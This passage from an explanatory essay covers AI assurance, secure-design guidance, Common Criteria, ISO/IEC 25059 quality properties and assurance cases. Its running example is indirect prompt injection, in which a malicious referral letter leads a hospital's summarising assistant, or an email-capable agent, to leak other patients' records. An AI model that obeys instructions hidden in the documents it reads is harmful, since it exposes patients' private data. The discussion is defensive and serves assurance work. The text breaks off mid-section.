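# AI assurance, secure design and the limits of independent verification

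## What assurance is and how it differs from secure design

AI assurance is the work of producing and communicating good grounds for believing a claim about an AI system. The claim may concern security, safety, accuracy, fairness or any other property someone wants to rely on. Assurance differs from secure design, which is the work of building a system to resist attack, misuse and failure, whether or not anyone outside can tell that it does.

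Suppose a software company sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patient records. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. An attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter, and the model might follow it and print another patient's details. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection. The company's engineer asks whether the assistant is secure against it. If it is not, the engineer can filter incoming letters, cut the assistant's access to other records or make a member of staff approve each output. The hospital's purchasing manager can do none of this. The manager has only the company's word that the assistant is secure, and asks what shows that it is. Other outsiders now ask for the same thing. techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, reported in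 June 2026 that investors require assurance evidence before they commit money and that insurers weigh it when they decide on cover. (techUK is a trade association, and DSIT is the British technology ministry.)

### Definitions of assurance and trustworthiness

The most exact definition of assurance is in *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the first part of standard 15026 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

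ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a "claim" as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of an unambiguously defined property. The claim must also state how much uncertainty is tolerable, how long it applies and under what conditions. "The assistant is secure" specifies none of these things. A usable claim might be that, for the next six months, fewer than one in 10,000 letters from a stated set of attacks will make version 3 of the assistant, with its default settings, reveal another patient's data, and that the testers are 95 per cent confident of this. The hospital can dispute such a claim, test it, or notice that its own installation has different settings.

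British government bodies and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, use looser wording. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that assurance "provides a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm", but not a guarantee. MITRE's definition is the furthest from the ISO wording. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life so that the system benefits its stakeholders.

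The difference between ISO's grounds and the British and MITRE processes matters little, because the processes produce the grounds. The boundary with secure design matters more. If the assistant's engineers find the injection flaw, repair it and tell nobody, they have done assurance by MITRE's definition, since they discovered a risk and managed it. By the British government's definition they have left out a necessary part, because they communicated nothing. "Compelling" and "justified" also differ in meaning, since a skilful salesman can make a compelling case on poor evidence. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, told an accountants' conference in 2025 that AI assurance had no fixed definition. The ISO wording is best for separating a good system from good evidence about it, because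 MITRE's definition calls both assurance.

Trustworthiness, the term used in the British definitions, is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on for a stated use, while trust is the confidence people actually have in it. *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026), a presentation from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), describes trust as a state of mind that varies between people and over time, and trustworthiness as a mixture of measurable characteristics. Standards such as ISO/IEC 25059 break that mixture into separate properties.

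In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, proposed a working test of whether a system is trustworthy. The system must dependably do what it should when people use it correctly, avoid doing undesirable things, and get people to use it correctly. Designers tend to forget the third condition. Tate's example is a self-driving car that cannot be trustworthy, however good its software, because it needs a bored passenger to take control suddenly after hours of inactivity.

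Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. People can come to trust a system without such justification. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have calmed passengers but was of no use to regulators.

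### What secure-design guidance requires

The best-known guidance on secure design for AI is *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (CISA, 2023). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it with agencies from sixteen other countries. It covers design, development, deployment and operation. At the design stage, the agencies advise developers to model the threats to their system by working out who might attack it, how, and with what effect. They also advise isolating externally supplied models as one would untrusted code, giving the system only the access it needs, and making its most secure settings the default. Where an AI component can trigger actions such as changing a file, developers should restrict the possible actions. For the hospital's assistant, this restriction would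 limit the harm from a malicious letter even if the model followed its instructions.

ETSI turned this guidance and a later British code of practice into a European standard (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains thirteen principles for the whole life of a system. Most of its provisions call for protective measures, but a good number call for evidence. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

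| Provision | Content | Purpose | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Protection | shall |
| 5.1.2-6 | Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs | Protection | shall |
| 5.2.2-2 | Control outside access to the model, for example by limiting the rate of requests | Protection | shall |
| 5.1.2-3 | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Evidence | shall |
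| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes of model components that others receive | Evidence | shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Evidence | shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Make design documentation available to the organisations that run the system | Evidence | should |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Evidence | should |
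| 5.2.5-3 | Share test findings with the organisations that run the system | Evidence | should |

(A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.)

ETSI therefore requires developers to create a good deal of evidence but, for much of it, only recommends that they share it. Developers must release the hashes and tell the organisations that run the system about threats they cannot resolve, but a company could meet every mandatory provision and still show the hospital no test results. The standard also does not settle how an assessor should check conformance. ETSI left that to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

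### How computer security came to grade evidence separately

The distinction is older than AI security. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It ranked computer systems in classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. For each class above D, it set requirements under four headings: security policy, accountability, assurance and documentation. Security policy and accountability concerned what the system did, such as controlling who could read a file and recording who did. Assurance concerned the reasons for believing that those controls worked. The two highest classes, B3 and A1, required the same security functions, but for A1 the vendor also had to supply a formal specification of the design and use mathematical methods to show that it agreed with the security policy.

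The Orange Book still gave each product a single grade, so a buyer could not ask for a few simple functions backed by very strong evidence. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that became the standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999, removed that restriction by listing security functions and assurance requirements in separate catalogues. A vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's claimed security functions, the threats it faces and the assumptions about its surroundings. A protection profile is a similar document that serves as a reusable template for a whole class of products. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against its security target, and a national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate.

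The depth of that examination has seven standard settings, the evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

| Level | Official name | Main evidence at this level |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory's own tests against a description of the functions |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design information and the developer's test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development site |
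| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design and at least some of the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precise notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A more rigorous design, and analysis against highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification of the design, with proofs |

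A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) requires more evidence about a product's security functions but does not add to those functions. An EAL5 product may therefore protect its owner less than an EAL2 product with a more ambitious security target. Researchers have since proposed assurance levels for AI audits on a related principle, grading audits by how much the auditor takes on trust.

Microsoft's Windows 2000 shows how much the meaning of a certificate depends on the security target. In October 2002 the operating system was certified at EAL4, with an added requirement on the repair of flaws. Its functions followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had published in 1999. The profile was meant for a well-managed community of users without hostile intent, where the danger was an accidental or casual breach, and it expressly excluded determined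 attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. It also assumed that administrators were competent and honest, that the machines stood in controlled premises, and that any other computer in contact with the system was under the same management and followed the same security policy.

An ordinary office computer on the public internet violates the last of these assumptions. The certificate meant that a laboratory had examined one configuration of Windows 2000, with particular updates, and had found that the listed functions were present and worked under the listed conditions. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This did not prove the certificate wrong, because the certificate did not cover hostile traffic from strangers' machines. But a buyer who took "EAL4" as a general judgment of Windows's security was relying on a conclusion that nobody had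 checked.

Such examinations are also slow and expensive. According to a 2021 survey cited in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek it because of the cost.

### Secure or not, assured or not

Security and assurance can vary separately, so the hospital's assistant could be in any of four situations. In one, it resists the malicious letters and the hospital has good evidence that it does, so the hospital can use it with a clear idea of the remaining risk.

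It may resist them even though nobody outside the company has any evidence that it does. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Even if the bridge is sound, a careful carter takes the long way round, and the builder loses the toll. In 2021, Tate thought AI developers were close to having real systems like this, whose use would be limited by people's ability to establish that they were trustworthy, not by any lack of trustworthiness.

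The assistant may also be insecure, with no evidence either way. A hospital that buys it takes a risk, but a cautious manager can at least recognize that risk.

The hospital with an insecure assistant and convincing evidence of its security is in the worst position, because the evidence gives it a reason to drop other precautions, such as checking outputs by hand or limiting which records the assistant can open. Evidence can mislead without any fraud. Tests cover only a sample of possible attacks, so an honest tester may miss the one that works. Good evidence may also support a different claim from the one people rely on, as with an office that relied on the Windows 2000 certificate to keep out intruders from the internet.

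### Why outsiders need evidence

NCSC and CISA observe that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand and evaluate the risks of the systems they use, and conclude that providers should take responsibility for security on their customers' behalf. That is sound advice, but a customer such as a hospital still has to choose between a provider that follows it and one that only claims to.

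The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars, and his analysis also applies to the assistant. Suppose hospitals would pay £120,000 for a secure assistant, which costs £100,000 to supply, and £60,000 for an insecure one, which costs £40,000. If hospitals cannot tell them apart and believe that half are secure, they will offer the average, £90,000. The careful company loses £10,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market or cuts its spending on security. The careless company makes £50,000. Hospitals eventually notice that only insecure products remain, and the price falls to £60,000. The hospital and the careful company no longer make a sale that would have left them £20,000 better off between them. Credible evidence of security would restore that sale if the evidence cost less than £20,000 per sale. An expensive process such as Common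 Criteria certification may therefore not be worth buying, even for a good product.

Different outsiders also need different evidence. Tate notes that a vendor wants to know that its liability is tolerable, a buyer that the product is worth its price, a regulator that it complies with the law, and the public that it will not harm bystanders. A test report on prompt injection might satisfy the hospital's security staff but be of little use to a data protection regulator deciding whether the company may lawfully process the records.

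### The vocabulary of assessment

Several words for the work of checking overlap in ordinary speech, and specialists do not always agree on them either.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluation of the assistant might show that 3 per cent of test attacks succeed, but others would decide whether that rate is acceptable. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim that fewer than 5 per cent succeed. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. Dstl contrasts verification, a check against the specification, with validation, a check against what the user needs. An assistant could meet its specification and still be useless on a ward if the specification left out handwritten notes. Formal verification is narrower again, and means using mathematical methods to establish that a system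 satisfies stated requirements.

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to determine whether claims are accurate or standards are met. The practice comes from finance, where auditors check company accounts for material error and fraud. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) complained that people in AI used "audit" for two different activities. It called them compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, and risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but only useful for risk assurance, where the value lies in judgement and knowledge of the context.

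Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, a guide from the European standards committee CEN, lists the steps as selecting what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing whether the evidence is adequate, deciding, and finally attesting to the result. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution told the ICAEW conference that his organisation already certifies companies against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate covers the company's management of AI, but a hospital could easily mistake it for a test of the assistant itself. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or test laboratory is competent and impartial.

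Dstl makes a related distinction between process-based assurance, which bases confidence on how a team built the system, and product-based assurance, which bases it on tests of the finished system. An assurance case, the structured argument that links evidence to a claim, generally contains both.

The terms for who does the checking come from contracts. The first party is the supplier, the second party is the customer or user, and a third party is independent of both. When the supplier's engineers attack the assistant with malicious letters, they carry out a first-party assessment. If the hospital's security staff do so before signing the contract, the assessment is second-party. If an outside laboratory with no stake in the sale does it, the assessment is third-party. All three can use the same method and even the same letters, but the assessors differ in their stake in the result and usually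 in how much of the system they can see.

### Whether the distinction is artificial

Many practitioners would say that assurance and secure design are two halves of one job, and they have good evidence. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes security assurance at Google as both verifying and improving the company's work on security controls. Google's red teams attack its own systems as an adversary would, then pass what they find to the people who make repairs. Dstl likewise wants assessors to try to make a system misbehave, and suspects that those who find no negative evidence have not looked hard enough. Engineers can then fix the faults that assessors find. CDEI suggested that the prospect of an outside audit may also lead developers to strengthen their internal checks, though it offered no measurements.

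The need for assurance also influences design. For class B3, the Orange Book required vendors to keep the security-critical core of a system small enough for thorough analysis and testing. NCSC and CISA point out that simpler, more transparent models may be easier to interpret for an audit. In both cases, the designer makes a choice partly to provide evidence, and that choice may well make the system safer.

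So a single activity can improve a system's security and provide evidence of it, but some activities do only one. If a red team attacks the assistant for a month, finds nothing to repair and publishes its methods and results, the hospital knows more about the assistant's security, which has not changed. If the engineers then find a flaw and fix it without telling anyone, the assistant becomes more secure, but the hospital knows slightly less about it because the published report describes a version that no longer runs. The fourth part of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard treats achieving a claim and showing that it has been achieved as two parts of one process.

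Secure design and assurance sometimes conflict. NCSC and CISA advise developers to give users usable outputs without detail that would help an attacker, and evidence about a system can also contain such detail. An engineer concerned only with resisting attacks would keep the rules of the assistant's letter filter secret, but an assessor acting for the hospital would need to read them.

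## Turning trustworthiness into properties that can be checked

An auditor cannot test whether an AI system is trustworthy until someone has decided which properties matter, how to measure them and what values are good enough. Suppose one auditor counts how often the hospital's record-summarising assistant leaves out a drug allergy, and another times how long staff need to shut it down. They could reach opposite verdicts on its trustworthiness without disputing any facts. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of a claim prevents this by requiring an unambiguously defined property and limits on its value.

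Software engineers choose such properties using quality models, which are structured lists of properties that they can set requirements for and measure.

### The SQuaRE standards and ISO/IEC 25010

ISO and IEC issued an early international quality model, ISO/IEC 9126, in 1991. According to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), it had six characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. The ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), later replaced ISO/IEC 9126. Its divisions include quality models, numbered 25010 to 25019, and measurement, numbered 25020 to 25029, according to *AI at work* (2021).

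A SQuaRE model divides quality into characteristics and each characteristic into sub-characteristics. Engineers then choose measures for each sub-characteristic. For example, one measure of maturity, a sub-characteristic of reliability, is the mean time between failures, which is the operating time divided by the number of failures. A program that failed four times in 1,000 hours of operation has a mean of 250 hours.

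The general model for software products is ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 edition has nine characteristics. The arc42 reference page *ISO/IEC 25059*, written for software architects, lists them alongside the items that the AI standard adds or changes.

| Characteristic | What it concerns | Added or changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Whether the functions meet users' needs | Functional adaptability; functional correctness (changed) |
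| Performance efficiency | Performance relative to the resources used | Environmental sustainability (second edition only) |
| Compatibility | Working alongside other systems | None |
| Interaction capability (formerly usability) | How well people can operate the system | User controllability; transparency |
| Reliability | Performing as specified over time | Robustness |
| Security | Protecting information and data | Intervenability |
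| Maintainability | Ease of modification | None |
| Flexibility (formerly portability) | Adapting to other uses and surroundings | None |
| Safety | Avoiding harm to people, business, property or the environment | None |

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

ISO and IEC published the AI standard, ISO/IEC 25059, in June 2023. ISO (2023) explains in the introduction that AI systems can replace human decisions, rely on noisy or incomplete data, behave probabilistically and adapt during operation. The standard extends the product quality model, which describes the system itself, and the quality-in-use model, which describes what happens when particular people use it in a particular setting.

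Functional correctness is the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision. ISO kept this definition from the general model but added a note that AI systems, especially those that use machine learning, do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. A payroll program that gets one payslip in a hundred wrong has a fault that needs repair, but an AI system with the same error rate may be working as intended. In a draft of the standard, ISO (2022) concluded that evaluators must therefore measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. Since a single error is not enough to fail an AI system, someone has to choose a tolerable error rate.

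Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". ISO's examples include unfamiliar, biased, invalid or adversarial inputs, outside interference and harsh surroundings.

Functional adaptability is the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. A system that switches between models when its surroundings change also qualifies, even if it does not learn continuously. More adaptability is not always better, because a system may reinforce its own doubtful choices, including a human bias. Adaptability also makes a system harder to assess. *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024) points out that a system that keeps learning may later measure better or worse than it did at first, so some suppliers sell "frozen" devices.

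ISO distinguishes two kinds of human control. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in the system's functioning appropriately and in good time, as when a doctor stops a faulty summary halfway. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard, as when an administrator cuts off the assistant's access to the records when it starts to reveal other patients' details. ISO considers it essential for intervenability that the operator can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one.

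Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders. This information might include training data, test results, logs or the responsible organisation's management practices. Of all the additions, transparency affects assurance most directly, because missing processing records can make a system harder to test and its failures harder to investigate. But the definition leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation, so a supplier could consider a two-page summary appropriate when an auditor would want the logs.

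The quality-in-use model adds two properties. One is transparency, which appears again here as part of user satisfaction. The other is societal and ethical risk mitigation, the degree to which the system reduces potential risks to society. ISO's note on it lists accountability, fairness, privacy, human control of technology and respect for the rule of law, among other concerns. No single measure could cover all of these, so an assessor would have to split the property again. For instance, the assessor might measure fairness in the hospital's assistant as the difference in error rates between men's and women's summaries.

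European standards bodies adopted the 2023 text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 25059 (2024), but ISO is already replacing it. The first edition builds on the 2011 version of ISO/IEC 25010, which had no separate characteristic for safety. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), follows the 2023 version of ISO/IEC 25010. It also adds environmental sustainability and a third model, for the quality of AI services, which includes traceability, service adaptability and customizability. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO still lists it as under development, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date.

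### From a property to a verdict

ISO/IEC 25059 names properties but contains no measures for them. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 25058, with guidance on evaluation. It recommends methods but gives no exact measurements or thresholds, because these depend on the system (ISO, 2024).

Methods for testing functional correctness include expert panels, comparison with an existing system, simulation, field trials and metamorphic testing. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, such as brightening an image slightly, and checks for that effect. Developers should use different data for training, for choosing between models and for the final test, and the test data should represent actual operation. For user controllability, testers can check whether a control works correctly, how long it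 takes, how many operations it needs and whether it still works when they introduce faults.

ISO also makes robustness testable. Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, so the evaluator first defines a bounded domain of normal operating conditions and measures performance across it. The evaluator then tests the system against rare events and attacks, looking for where it breaks.

The last steps come from ISO/IEC 25040, the general SQuaRE standard for evaluation. As Trenta describes them, the evaluator takes measurements, rates each against a target and may then combine the ratings. The result is a pass/fail decision or a quality score.

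Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that reads chest X-rays as they arrive and moves urgent ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital first defines an X-ray as urgent if two radiologists agree that the patient needs treatment within an hour, with a third settling any disagreement. It also defines the domain as frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken on the hospital's own machines. It then writes four requirements and has the system tested.

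| Property | Requirement | Measure and threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Find the urgent films | At most 2% of urgent films missed | 3 of 300 missed (1%) |
| Functional correctness | Keep the front of the queue clear of other films | At most 15% of non-urgent films flagged | 270 of 2,700 flagged (10%) |
| Robustness | Find urgent films from portable bedside machines, whose images are often poorer | At most 4% of urgent portable films missed | 6 of 200 missed (3%), in a separate test set |
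| Intervenability | Return the queue to order of arrival when a radiologist turns the sorting off | Every attempt completed within 10 seconds, including during network faults | 50 of 50 completed, the slowest in 7 seconds |

The measured values meet all four thresholds, although the true miss rate could still be above 2 per cent because the sample had only 300 films. The second requirement is needed because a system could meet the first by flagging every film. The intervenability row uses success rate and response time, two simple measures that *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recommends in a review of possible metrics for the standard. The review also offers metrics for the other AI additions, but leaves their empirical validation to future work. ISO is preparing a second edition of 25058 that will include a set of quality measures.

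### Two published evaluations

Published evaluations that apply ISO/IEC 25059 to real systems concentrate on whether the system gives correct results. Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues (2025) evaluated functional suitability, the first characteristic in the standard's quality model, in *Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems*. They considered three systems and rejected two. One, which judged people's skills from videos, needed too much computing and gave subjective results. The other came from the car industry, where confidentiality made the necessary documents hard to obtain.

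The third system predicted how the weather, holidays and similar conditions would change electricity use by different types of customer. It used 266 fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that use graded categories such as "mild" instead of exact values. It had to predict the size and the direction of the change, each with an accuracy above 60 per cent. The evaluators ran 338 tests for each of these two requirements.

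Accuracy was slightly above 60 per cent, which met the threshold, so functional correctness scored 100 out of 100 even though the system could still be wrong almost four times in ten. The tests exercised only 41.35 per cent of the rules, up from 34.61 per cent before the developers added data. The untested rules included some for cold or hot days in spring and autumn. The completeness of testing therefore scored 0, but functional suitability as a whole scored 3 out of 5. Oviedo Lama and colleagues concluded that their scoring needed stricter thresholds. The company put off further tests because its users were satisfied and it lacked staff and time.

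This was also an easy case because the system always gave the same output for the same input, and the evaluators could use its written rules to calculate how much they had tested. A large language model has no such rules and may answer the same question differently each time.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two systems already in use. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. A specialist set an acceptable range for each image, and the company required at least 70 per cent of the estimates to fall within range. The system succeeded on 35 of 42 images, or 83 per cent. Albertini and colleagues repeatedly resampled these results to calculate a plausible range of 71 to 93 per cent for the true rate, and they advised monitoring because the lower end was so close to the limit.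 The failures occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck. In ISO's terms, these are robustness failures. An average over all 42 images doesn't show them, and the success rate might well fall below 70 per cent in a foggy week.

The other system detects credit card fraud. The company required it to catch at least 98 per cent of frauds, and it caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1 per cent. It also flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more than half of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable among 109 million legitimate transactions, but the requirement set no limit on false alarms.

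### What the standard leaves to its user

Much of the research on software quality for AI concerns what these standards omit. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and classed 13 as mainly about the limits of existing quality models. The complaints about ISO/IEC 25059 were that it has too few AI-specific items, lacks metrics, thresholds and test methods, does not cover all the requirements of the EU AI Act, and overlooks some stakeholders.

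The lack of thresholds is partly deliberate, and ISO's reason is sound, because a 2 per cent miss rate could be excellent for sorting holiday photographs and unacceptable for detecting cardiac arrests. One way to choose a threshold is to measure how well people now do the task. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, suggest requiring a diagnostic system to be at least as accurate as the average doctor in a group. If a hospital's radiologists miss 4 per cent of urgent films when they sort the queue, a 2 per cent limit is demanding, but if they miss 0.5 per cent, the same limit would let the hospital buy a system that performs worse than they do. This method works only for tasks that people already do. An expert whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could set a clear threshold for problems that were "too abstract".

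Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much weight each group's interests get. The X-ray supplier would like a lenient limit, and the hospital may worry about its radiologists' time, but patients are the ones harmed by a missed film. An auditor can establish that the system met the 2 per cent limit without judging whether 2 per cent was the right limit.

Properties can also conflict, and the standard does not rank them. The X-ray system gives each film an urgency score and flags those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces the number of urgent films missed but increases false alarms. ISO advises developers to set such cut-offs together with the system's business users. It also notes that functional correctness can conflict with robustness and with performance efficiency.

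An evaluator who wants a single result has to weigh the properties explicitly. The method that Trenta describes divides each measurement by a benchmark, such as the best value on record, and multiplies the result by a weight for the characteristic:

Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Q is the overall score, Wᵢ the weight of characteristic i, Mᵢⱼ its measurement j and Bᵢⱼ the benchmark. Suppose the hospital uses one measure per characteristic and gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and robustness and intervenability 0.2 each. A system that equals the best on record for correctness and robustness, but whose off switch works only half the time, would score 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 out of 1. The score is high even though the faulty off switch might rule out the purchase. The electricity predictor scored 3 out of 5 for a similar reason.

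Separate minimum requirements prevent this kind of compensation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve code that language models write, treats correctness as a minimum requirement, so a technique that makes code faster but breaks its functions does not count as an improvement. Trenta considers a pass or fail result sufficient for certification and a score more useful to industry and users. For safety properties, though, pass or fail seems better for buyers too.

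The same measured rates can have different practical consequences in different contexts. In the invented X-ray test, one film in ten was urgent. The system flagged 297 urgent films and 270 others, so 52 per cent of its flags were right. Suppose that in the hospital only two films in a hundred are urgent. At the same rates, out of 1,000 films, the system would flag nearly all of the 20 urgent films and 98 of the other 980, so only about one flag in six would be right. Radiologists might start to ignore the flags, even though the system still met every requirement in the table.

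### How well the model fits general-purpose AI

To apply the published standard, someone must define the tasks an AI system performs and set requirements for each. This works for an X-ray sorter or a fraud detector. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list the tasks, because customers will use the model for legal drafting, programming, medical questions and purposes nobody has thought of yet. The developer also cannot easily describe a bounded domain, because the input may be any text in any language.

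Trenta nevertheless argues that evaluators of language models already work in a way that fits the ISO standards. Trenta's example is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a Stanford University benchmark. According to Trenta, it covers 36 models in 42 standard scenarios, with 57 measures under 13 characteristics. Some of those characteristics, such as toxicity, are not in ISO's list, but SQuaRE allows evaluators to add their own.

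SQuaRE is therefore flexible enough to describe tests of general-purpose models, but that flexibility makes conformity with it weak evidence that an evaluation covered the right properties. ISO intends its list to be used to check whether a set of requirements is complete, which works only if the list contains the properties that matter. Other quality models have gaps too. *AgentSLA* (2025) examined six quality models for AI software that follow ISO/IEC 25010 and found that only two addressed sustainability and that two left out explainability and accountability.

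Dangerous capabilities are a harder problem. Functional suitability measures how well a system does what its user needs, so a model that gave a terrorist accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would score well on functional correctness for that request. An assessor could write a requirement against such answers under safety or societal risk mitigation, but the standard gives no guidance on which capabilities are dangerous, what help a model may give with them, or how to measure that help.

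The quality model is easier to use on a product built from a general-purpose model. The hospital's assistant has a defined task, known users and a limited set of documents, so the hospital can set thresholds for omissions, performance on handwritten notes and the time an administrator needs to shut the assistant down. The results apply only to that product, so a legal assistant running on the same language model would need its own requirements and tests.

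AI agents use a model to plan and carry out actions with other software, which makes even a defined product difficult to assess one property at a time. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that their practices gave only partial protection against high-risk actions. It recommends testing whole workflows as well as individual features. If the hospital's assistant could also send email, it might read letters accurately, open only the records it was allowed to and send messages without error. A malicious letter could still lead it to combine these functions and send a patient's record to a stranger.

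## How an assurance case argues from evidence to a claim

The hospital's X-ray system passed all four of its tests, but those tests used films the hospital had already taken, and the hospital wants to know how the system will perform next year. To get from the test results to a claim about next year, someone has to show, among other things, that next year's films will resemble the test films and that the installed software is the software that was tested. In an assurance case, the supplier writes these steps down as a structured argument, with evidence for each, so that other people can look for the weak ones. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, says such a document can build confidence and consensus among the people who rely on a system and record how its makers reasoned.

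Safety cases spread through British industry after accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first to the nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Older regulation had mostly prescribed particular precautions. With safety cases, regulators set a goal and left operators to show how they would meet it, because operators knew their own technology best and detailed rules soon went out of date.

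### The parts of a case

The two dominant notations for assurance cases are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of CAE. A claim is a true-or-false statement, as in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. GSN, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, has much the same parts under other names and has separate symbols for context and assumptions.

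| Part | Name in CAE | Name in GSN | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the case should establish | Claim | Goal | The system will miss few urgent films |
| The reasoning that links one level to the next | Argument | Strategy | If the test was sound and conditions stay the same, the test result will hold in use |
| Data or records | Evidence | Solution | The test report |
| The conditions under which the claim applies | Usually part of the claim's wording | Context | Frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken in this hospital |
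| Something the case takes as true | Assumption or side claim | Assumption | The hospital will go on treating the same kinds of patient |

Both notations produce a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The notation affects how easily people can read a case, but it makes little difference to whether the reasoning is sound.

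### Building and attacking a case for the X-ray system

Suppose the supplier claims that, for the next twelve months, version 4 of the system, with its default settings, will miss at most 3 per cent of the hospital's urgent frontal chest X-rays of adults. The system missed 1 per cent in the test, but the supplier set the limit at 3 because the sample was small.

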